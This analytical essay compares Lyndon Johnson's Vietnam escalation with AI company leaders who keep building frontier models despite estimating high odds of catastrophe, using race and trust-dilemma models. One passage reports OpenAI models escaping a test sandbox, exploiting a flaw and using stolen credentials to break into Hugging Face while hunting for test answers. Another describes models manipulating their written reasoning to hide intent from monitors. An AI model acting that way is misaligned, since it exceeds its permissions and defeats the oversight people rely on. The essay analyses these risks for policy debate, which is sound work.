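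Dwight Eisenhower accepted communist rule over the northern half of Vietnam in 1954 and won re-election two years later. But he was a Republican and a celebrated general who had just ended the Korean War, so he was harder to accuse of weakness than Johnson. Ellsberg suspected that politicians had always overestimated McCarthyism's power at the polls. His theory holds even if they did, because it depends on what presidents feared. But his suspicion suggests that escalating may have been a greater risk for Johnson than the political backlash he was trying to avoid.

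Johnson may also have been protecting his legislation more than his job. *No Good Choices*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that his choices in July 1965 make sense only in light of his domestic programme. On 30 June Congress had nearly defeated his bill to subsidise rents for poor families, and the voting rights bill had not yet passed. A bitter argument over who lost Vietnam could have turned votes he needed against him. This motive is more public-spirited than fear for his office, but either one would make an immediate defeat in Vietnam worse for him than a slow one. Humphrey reached the opposite conclusion and warned that the war would draw effort away from the domestic programme.

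### Do other wars follow the pattern?

One war can't show whether leaders generally fight on to protect themselves. Sarah Croco, a political scientist, compared leaders across many wars between states in *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011). Like Prorok, she counted leaders as culpable if they were in power when the war began or had political ties to someone who was. The public was likely to punish culpable leaders who lost, but tended to spare those who had inherited the war without such ties. Culpable leaders were also more likely to achieve a favourable result.

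Croco's explanation is that leaders who expect punishment have more reason to hold out for better terms. Another possibility is that leaders start wars they expect to win, while outsiders often take power because a war is already going badly.

Hein Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) examines how the type of government affects what happens to leaders who lose wars. Using statistics on many wars and a detailed study of the First World War, Goemans argues that leaders of governments between democracy and full dictatorship have the strongest reason to gamble, because even a modest defeat can bring exile, prison or death. Democratic leaders usually lose only their office after a modest defeat, so by this reasoning Johnson had less to fear than the German leaders of 1917.

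Nixon does not fit any simple version of the theory. He belonged to the other party and had not started the war, so by Croco's definition he was not culpable and could have blamed his predecessors for a defeat. Yet he kept the war going for four more years. He may have believed in the cause or thought voters would blame him anyway.

### What the records can prove about motive

The Pentagon Papers were compiled without the White House archives or most records of what presidents said in private meetings. One contributor warned that the reasons given in widely circulated papers "do not reliably indicate why recommendations were made the way they were". Ellsberg adds that a president has no superior to persuade, and so writes down less than anyone else. Telephone recordings supply only some of what is missing.

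The records rule out the explanation that Johnson sent an army because his advisers had promised him a quick victory. But they can't show that he would have withdrawn if he had not feared punishment at home, because in most years concern for his office, his reputation and his country all gave him reason to stay.

The months after the 1964 election offer the best chance to distinguish between Johnson's motives. Voters threatened him as little as they ever would, but he still believed in the cause and dreaded being the one who lost as much as before. He escalated more in those months than any president had until then, so concern about the next election doesn't explain the escalation well on its own.

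## What have AI leaders said about the danger, and what have they built?

Unlike Johnson, the heads of the leading AI companies have stated their doubts openly, and several have estimated the probability of disaster.

Their main argument for building AI anyway is older than OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI lab, the year before. In June Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" at the lab he was proposing. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, many of which became public through Musk's later lawsuit. The two men and several others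 founded OpenAI that December. They had no earlier decision to defend and had spent nothing on the lab, so neither self-justification nor sunk costs can explain why they began.

In January 2023, Altman said that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us" (Fortune, 2023). That May, he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'* reports that the statement's organisers kept it short to avoid disagreement among the signatories.

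### How likely do they think disaster is?

Musk put the chance that AI destroys the world at up to 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put it at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Google's Sundar Pichai gave no number but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". He was still optimistic because he expected people to rally as the danger grew. That September, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

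These figures are hard to compare because Musk was talking about destruction, while people might survive some of the futures Amodei would call really bad. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds, and that some people count the collapse of civilisation as "doom" while others mean only extinction.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. He was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over the danger. Hubinger added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under human control (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026)).

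These numbers are better evidence of what the speakers believe than of how dangerous AI is. They also don't show how far the risk would fall if the speaker's own company stopped, which matters more to the decision to continue. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% could carry on with a clear conscience if they thought it would still be 19% without their company.

### Anthropic: a pause, if others pause too

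Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they had expected AI to be enormously important and thought someone needed to build it well, because the models are unpredictable and hard to control. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay on the risks, in which he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether human institutions were mature enough to use it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) notes that he also criticised "doomerism" as exaggerated.

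On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In May Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

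On 4 June Clark and Marina Favaro published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that slowing AI down, if that were possible, would "likely be a good thing", and that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development. They did not offer to pause alone, but Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did too and each could verify that the others had stopped.

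Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a coordinated pause would be hard to arrange. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and a lab that cheated might take the lead. Favaro and Clark wrote that a single lab could pause at once, but that this "accomplishes much less", since it would mainly change which company was in front.

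They compared the task with arms control treaties, whose systems of inspection and trust took decades to build, and said there would not be that much time for AI. Clark's own forecast left about two and a half years. If his timing is right and the comparison is fair, Anthropic's condition for pausing will probably not be met before AI systems start building their successors.

Most of the document describes how much faster Anthropic had become. In May 2026, Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard test, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled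 person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

Claude was weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and its best model suggested a better one in 64% of them. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic kept building after June. It suspended access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks that summer, but it did so to comply with American export controls. None of this broke its promise, which was to slow down only if others did too.

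### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow the whole frontier on purpose. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

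They did not ask for a pause, or for any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of a pause later, with an outside party to support it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list as it stood that day, with 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Amodei and Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026), and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival lab, had signed.

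The signers were a small minority of the staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces an early estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than others. The post's list of prominent signers includes neither Altman nor Hassabis, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped with the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

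The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a reply from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. His objection partly answers Sinofsky's, because if rivals would carry on, the signatories have a reason not to stop alone. But Sinofsky is right that they could still choose to stop despite competitive pressure.

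Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause extinction, thought the signatories had played down their own fears. They had opened by saying that AI could bring a dramatically better future, but that this was not guaranteed. Soares said experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or more than 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about its safety.

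### OpenAI: "the only way"

In December 2025 OpenAI said recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers didn't share what they learned about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger research prototype had broken out of a closed test environment. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

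Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI restricted the prototype and paused some training. Altman said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. In another interview that month, he said "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes people, though he didn't think it meant the end of the world (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the breach.

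In *An Alien Mind*, which followed within days, Pachocki describes two main ways of training a model to behave well, and says neither is reliable. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, but it may go wrong in situations the training didn't cover. In the Hugging Face break-in, the models avoided tricking people, as they had learned to, but still went against the spirit of their training in other ways. Developers can also try to give a model a good character through the text it first learns from. But if they then train it hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to twist good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

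Pachocki also says there is no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it has learned to new situations, so OpenAI has to watch what its models do. Its main way of doing this depends on not training the model's written reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models now mix that reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to train those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

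His strongest argument for continuing is the need for defence. He expects AI agents to become able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and he thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. There is some evidence that this can work. Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, so the bottleneck became fixing flaws rather than finding them. But attackers can use the same ability, and the need for defence is a clearer reason to give defenders good models first than to build the next ones at full speed.

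Pachocki gives a different reason for OpenAI's focus on recursive self-improvement. He calls it "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He says OpenAI reasoned similarly around 2017, when it sought far more computing power than it had planned because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence what AI would do to the world.

This is close to what Ellsberg called a desperate proposal, which recommends a course because it is the only one that avoids defeat. Unlike Ellsberg's advisers, Pachocki spends most of the essay on what could go wrong. He also says that greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term, may not be the right choice for researchers as a group. But he doesn't ask how much good OpenAI could do from second or third place, or how bad losing the lead would be compared with the dangers he describes.

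OpenAI's first priority, he writes, is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment while finding ways to keep people involved. Fortune reported OpenAI's figures on its progress. In mid-August, a few weeks after Pachocki signed "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

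The companies have also committed to spending years in advance. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A month earlier Anthropic had announced a deal, worth tens of billions of dollars, to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Money promised under a contract becomes a sunk cost only when it is paid, but a company that can't cancel the contract saves less by slowing down and still needs the revenue it expected from new models.

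### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google's leaders have said less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's about slowing down. Hassabis has been open to a pause if everyone joined it, which is roughly Anthropic's position. Google DeepMind's most prominent signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its safety and alignment work. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and its parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend more than $90 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects. Google also profits when Anthropic grows, because it sells chips to Anthropic and owns part of the company.

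Musk's actions contrast most sharply with his words. *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* points out that in March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI research while he was launching his own AI company, xAI. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and has since merged with SpaceX, his rocket company. In court in 2026 he said he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI and expected it to be smarter than any person as soon as the following year. He said he had helped to found OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to Google. That could also be a reason to found xAI, but it would justify any number of new competitors, each of which gives the others another rival to fear. xAI was not among the companies whose staff signed "Pacing the Frontier".

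### Did they say something different in private?

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, claiming they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. The case produced the best evidence so far of what AI leaders said to each other, but it had little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. When Musk's lawyer said everyone could die because of AI, she called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field (TechRadar). On 18 May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

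The emails from 2015 and 2016 show that leaders worried about AI in private much as they did in public, and worried a great deal about who would build it first. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad if DeepMind won. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Brockman and Sutskever later recalled that Musk had feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most tasks.

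That fear quickly drove up the sums involved. Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion of funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google's spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. O'Brien reports in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) that Musk and Altman agreed on one thing at the trial: building AI would take enormous amounts of money.

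What they said in private clearly differed from what they said in public on one subject, openness. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Two months later Brockman told Musk he planned to tell a magazine's fact checker that OpenAI might not always give its research away. His planned answer did not mention that sharing helped with recruitment.

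The 2026 testimony adds less, since Altman spoke mostly about Musk's wish for control. He described a "hair-raising" moment when Musk suggested that control of OpenAI might pass to Musk's own children (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). Former board members testified that they had removed Altman in 2023 partly because of concerns about his honesty and candour, which is a reason to be cautious about what he says on risk. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. Altman says he has no direct stake, though he holds an indirect one through Y Combinator.

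Most of these emails come from before OpenAI had a product to sell. Nobody outside the companies has a comparable private record from 2025 and 2026 to check recent statements against.

Altman's public position has shifted. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. That July, according to Lichtenberg (2025), he agreed with almost all of an interviewer's fears about AI while offering a hopeful vision. After the break-in at Hugging Face he talked about pacing development, and in September 2026 he said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He may have changed his mind as events changed, which would be sensible, or he may have adapted to his audience, and we can't tell which from his public remarks.

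### Is the talk of extinction marketing?

Many people think the warnings are a sales technique. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and safety rules may cost small competitors more than large ones. Anthropic's call in June made people suspicious because the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public only days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion (Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026)). The Miami Herald wrote that "the safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar". In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

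The Internet Governance Project (2026) argued that most people who once predicted extinction had retreated to predicting mass unemployment, while the American unemployment rate was only 4.3%. But three months later Hubinger was giving odds on extinction, which counts against the claim of a retreat.

His statement also fits poorly with the theory that the warnings are marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product is an odd way to attract them. Some people called the statement calculated fear marketing, but others called it a communications disaster, and the marketing theory doesn't explain much if it fits both readings.

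The older emails are better evidence that the fear is real. Before he had an AI company to promote, Altman was privately asking whether anyone could stop AI. When he and Musk drafted the opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, which Musk said was meant to attract top talent, they wrote about benefiting humanity and did not mention extinction. Of the first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier", 267 signed anonymously, so they gained no personal publicity. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 and has no AI company of his own to promote, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%.

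Leaders can believe a warning and still profit from it, so evidence that they are sincere doesn't show that they have lost anything by giving it. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training while they investigated what their models had done, and that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Anthropic probably lost some sales by announcing Mythos in April without releasing it. But its staff were already using the model, and when it surveyed 130 of them in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without AI.

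## Is AI scaling escalation, a race or a reasoned bet?

The heads of the leading AI companies have said their work could end in disaster, but they have continued it. Escalation of commitment is one possible reason. Another is that they are in a race, where stopping alone would achieve little. Or they may have weighed the risks and decided that continuing is the better bet. These explanations can overlap, but they call for different remedies. Replacing a leader might end an escalation but would do little about a race, and nobody needs to stop if the bet is sound.

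### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

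A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 from its own success and 1 − e from a rival's, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If n teams all choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/μ from the cut. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if this is above 1.

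With μ at 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. Two teams with an enmity of only 0.5 both choose full safety, and there is no disaster. The bitter rivals in this model cut safety even though they have no sunk costs or reputation to defend, understand the risk perfectly, and would lose everything in a disaster.

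More information can make the race more dangerous. If μ is 2, skill matters more relative to cutting corners, and two bitter rivals who know neither team's capability choose full safety. Under the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leading team that sees a rival close behind. AI companies release models and publish test results, so they have a fairly good idea of where their rivals stand.

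The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model can choose how carefully to race, but they can't stop. The model is therefore not an argument against the inspections that Anthropic wants before it would pause, which would show whether rivals had stopped. The model also assumes that the first AI settles everything and that safety work always slows a team down. The danger would be smaller if second place were worth having, or if some safety work also made AI systems more useful.

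### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a small version of such a race for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

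Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules gave people an incentive to take risks even in the 90% group. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. A player who chose Unsafe just once against such a rival would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 units. But if both players always chose Unsafe, each would expect only about 7 units.

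From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and that their general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved.

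The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In a statistical model that included both players' previous moves and their positions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. At those odds, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe becomes about 70%. In the most detailed model, the odds were about 1.8 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe.

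The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is weaker. In the most detailed model, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the model left out each person's first choice. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients imply that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again, possibly because people who like taking risks get ahead by taking them, which would hide any effect of position.

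The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much risk people would have taken alone. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, the result suggests that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, so a race could get worse even if no one in it is reckless by nature.

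### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. An agreement to stop is fragile because each side gains by breaking it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In the paper's example, both countries score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too, because it would score 10 instead of 2.

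Holding back can be a government's better choice even if it isn't certain that its rival will do the same. If t is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), so holding back is better whenever t is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could make an agreement work. But the threshold depends on the payoffs they assume, and a government that expected more from winning, or feared losing more, would need much more confidence that its rival would hold back.

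In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If he is right about China, racing is the better choice in both games. The games differ only in what the United States should do if China would pause, and his argument doesn't cover that case.

Which game the companies are in depends on how likely they think disaster is, and how bad. Suppose a joint halt is worth 0, winning alone is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −k. A company whose rivals have stopped should also stop if the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + k). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. At Dario Amodei's estimate of 25%, stopping together is better if disaster is more than three times as bad as winning is good. Anthropic's position is that it would expect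 to slow down if others verifiably did, which is consistent with being in a trust dilemma. But as long as nobody can verify a slowdown, a company can make that promise without having to act on it.

### What if rivals would carry on?

In the earlier example, a leader with a failing project continues if p(W + L) exceeds q(D − L), where p is the chance of success, W is the leader's prize for success, L is the leader's loss from being removed, q is the chance of catastrophe and D is the leader's loss in a catastrophe. The inequality assumes that stopping the project removes the risk of catastrophe, which it wouldn't do if rivals carried on.

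Let r be the chance of catastrophe that remains if this leader stops. Stopping is then worth −(1 − r)L − rD, while continuing is still worth pW − (1 − p − q)L − qD. The leader continues when

p(W + L) > (q − r)(D − L).

The leader should therefore be modeled as weighing only the risk added by continuing, q − r, rather than the whole risk. With p at 0.3, W at 5, L at 10, D at 100 and q at 0.1, the left side is 4.5. If r is 0, the right side is 9 and the leader stops. If r is 0.08, the right side falls to 1.8 and the leader continues. The two sides are equal at r = 0.05, and above that the leader continues.

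This leader is in a trust dilemma, since he stops if he expects his rivals to stop and continues if he expects them to continue. Two such leaders could both go on indefinitely if each expected the other to continue. Each would expect −14.5 from continuing, though both would prefer the −10 they would get from stopping together.

The leader continues only because he faces both a race and the loss of his job. At r = 0.08, stopping is worth −17.2 to him, partly because of that loss. If he could stop without any personal loss, stopping would be worth −8 and he would stop, despite the rivals. A leader may therefore be telling the truth about his competitors and also be protecting himself.

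Society may also still want him to stop. In the earlier example, society expected −11.5 from continuing and −1 from stopping. If stopping leaves an 8% chance of a catastrophe that costs society 100, the value of stopping falls to about −8.9, which is still better than continuing. Society would want this leader to continue only if r were above about 0.106, which means stopping would have to make catastrophe slightly more likely than continuing does.

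The leader's choice also depends on how bad he thinks losing is. If L equals D, the right side is zero and he continues as long as there is any chance of success. Bessent came close to this view when he said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". In the race model, an enmity of 1 also means that L equals D for the teams.

Katzke and Futerman show that the decision to race can depend on how bad a government thinks losing would be. They imagine that the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead, because 20% is worse than 10%. But suppose that 5 of those 20 points are loss of control and 15 are Chinese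 dominance, and that dominance is a quarter as bad as human extinction. If loss of control counts as extinction, holding back is then as bad as an 8.75% chance of extinction. That is less than the 10% risk of going ahead, so the United States should hold back. Not everyone in a race has thought losing it was the worst possible outcome. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test.

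### Races that were not happening

A leader can't observe r, so he has to estimate what rivals would do if he stopped. Intelligent people with secret information have got such estimates badly wrong.

The physicist Leo Szilárd conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea quiet for years because he saw how dangerous it was. Then German scientists split the uranium atom. In August 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt urging him to act. Szilárd's fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and was about to start a war. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, partly because a bomb would have come too late for the war. American scientists, still racing Germany, achieved their first chain reaction that December.

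The United States started its atomic bomb project because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended that threat, but the project continued, and the United States tested its bomb in July. The war with Japan had given the government another reason to go on. Szilárd organised a petition asking the government not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender.

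Daniel Ellsberg had a similar experience before he worked on Vietnam. In the late 1950s he was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and secret estimates forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred able to reach America. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg recalls working 70-hour weeks and not joining RAND's pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty.

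Intelligence estimates can also understate a rival's progress. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949. A government that had relaxed because of that forecast would have been surprised.

The race between AI companies is real, since they release competing products every few months, but no company can know whether the others would continue at full speed if it stopped. AI companies also have the same reason to boast that Khrushchev had. When a company tells investors that it will soon have far stronger models, its rivals hear it too.

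China's position is less clear. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among about five companies and one between the superpowers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They fear that American talk of a race, such as President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", could provoke one. If they are right, acting on a high estimate of r may make the estimate come true. But China could also start racing quietly, and a company that had stopped might not find out in time.

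### The case for a reasoned bet

AI could bring enormous benefits, and someone might judge them worth a small risk of catastrophe. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction. He reasoned that AI might save humanity from the other dangers it faces.

This reasoning supports building AI eventually, but it gives less guidance on how fast to build it. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would halve the number of deaths in the world, now roughly 60 million a year. Each year of delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the people alive. If a year of safety work cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points, waiting would save more lives than it lost. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% or 25% should find a reduction that small easy to achieve, unless they think a year's delay would hardly reduce the risk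 because others would keep building.

If Pachocki is right about the need for defence, q could be smaller than r, because the company's own systems would prevent disasters that others would cause. The leader should then continue even if he doesn't care about his job. But this argument holds only if the company's models prevent more harm than the company adds by advancing the technology and pushing its rivals to hurry.

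Altman's 2015 case for building AI before Google did was a version of the argument that a careful developer is better than a careless one. Suppose a careless lab has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins the race. If a careful lab with a 5% chance joins and is equally likely to win, the overall risk falls to 12.5%. But if competition makes both labs hurry, raising their risks to 30% and 15%, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful lab had stayed out. No one knows which scenario is closer to what happened when OpenAI and Anthropic joined.

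Governments have their own version of this argument. Amodei has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" before authoritarian states do. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be preferable, but they reply that building a technology able to defeat every other army would give China a reason to attack American data centres before the technology was finished. It would also give the few people who controlled it enough power to end democracy at home.

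In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the bet on moral grounds. He imagines a taxi reaching a bridge that has begun to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. An AI company offers much larger benefits, but it risks eight billion lives, can't reliably estimate the odds, and hasn't asked the people it puts at risk.

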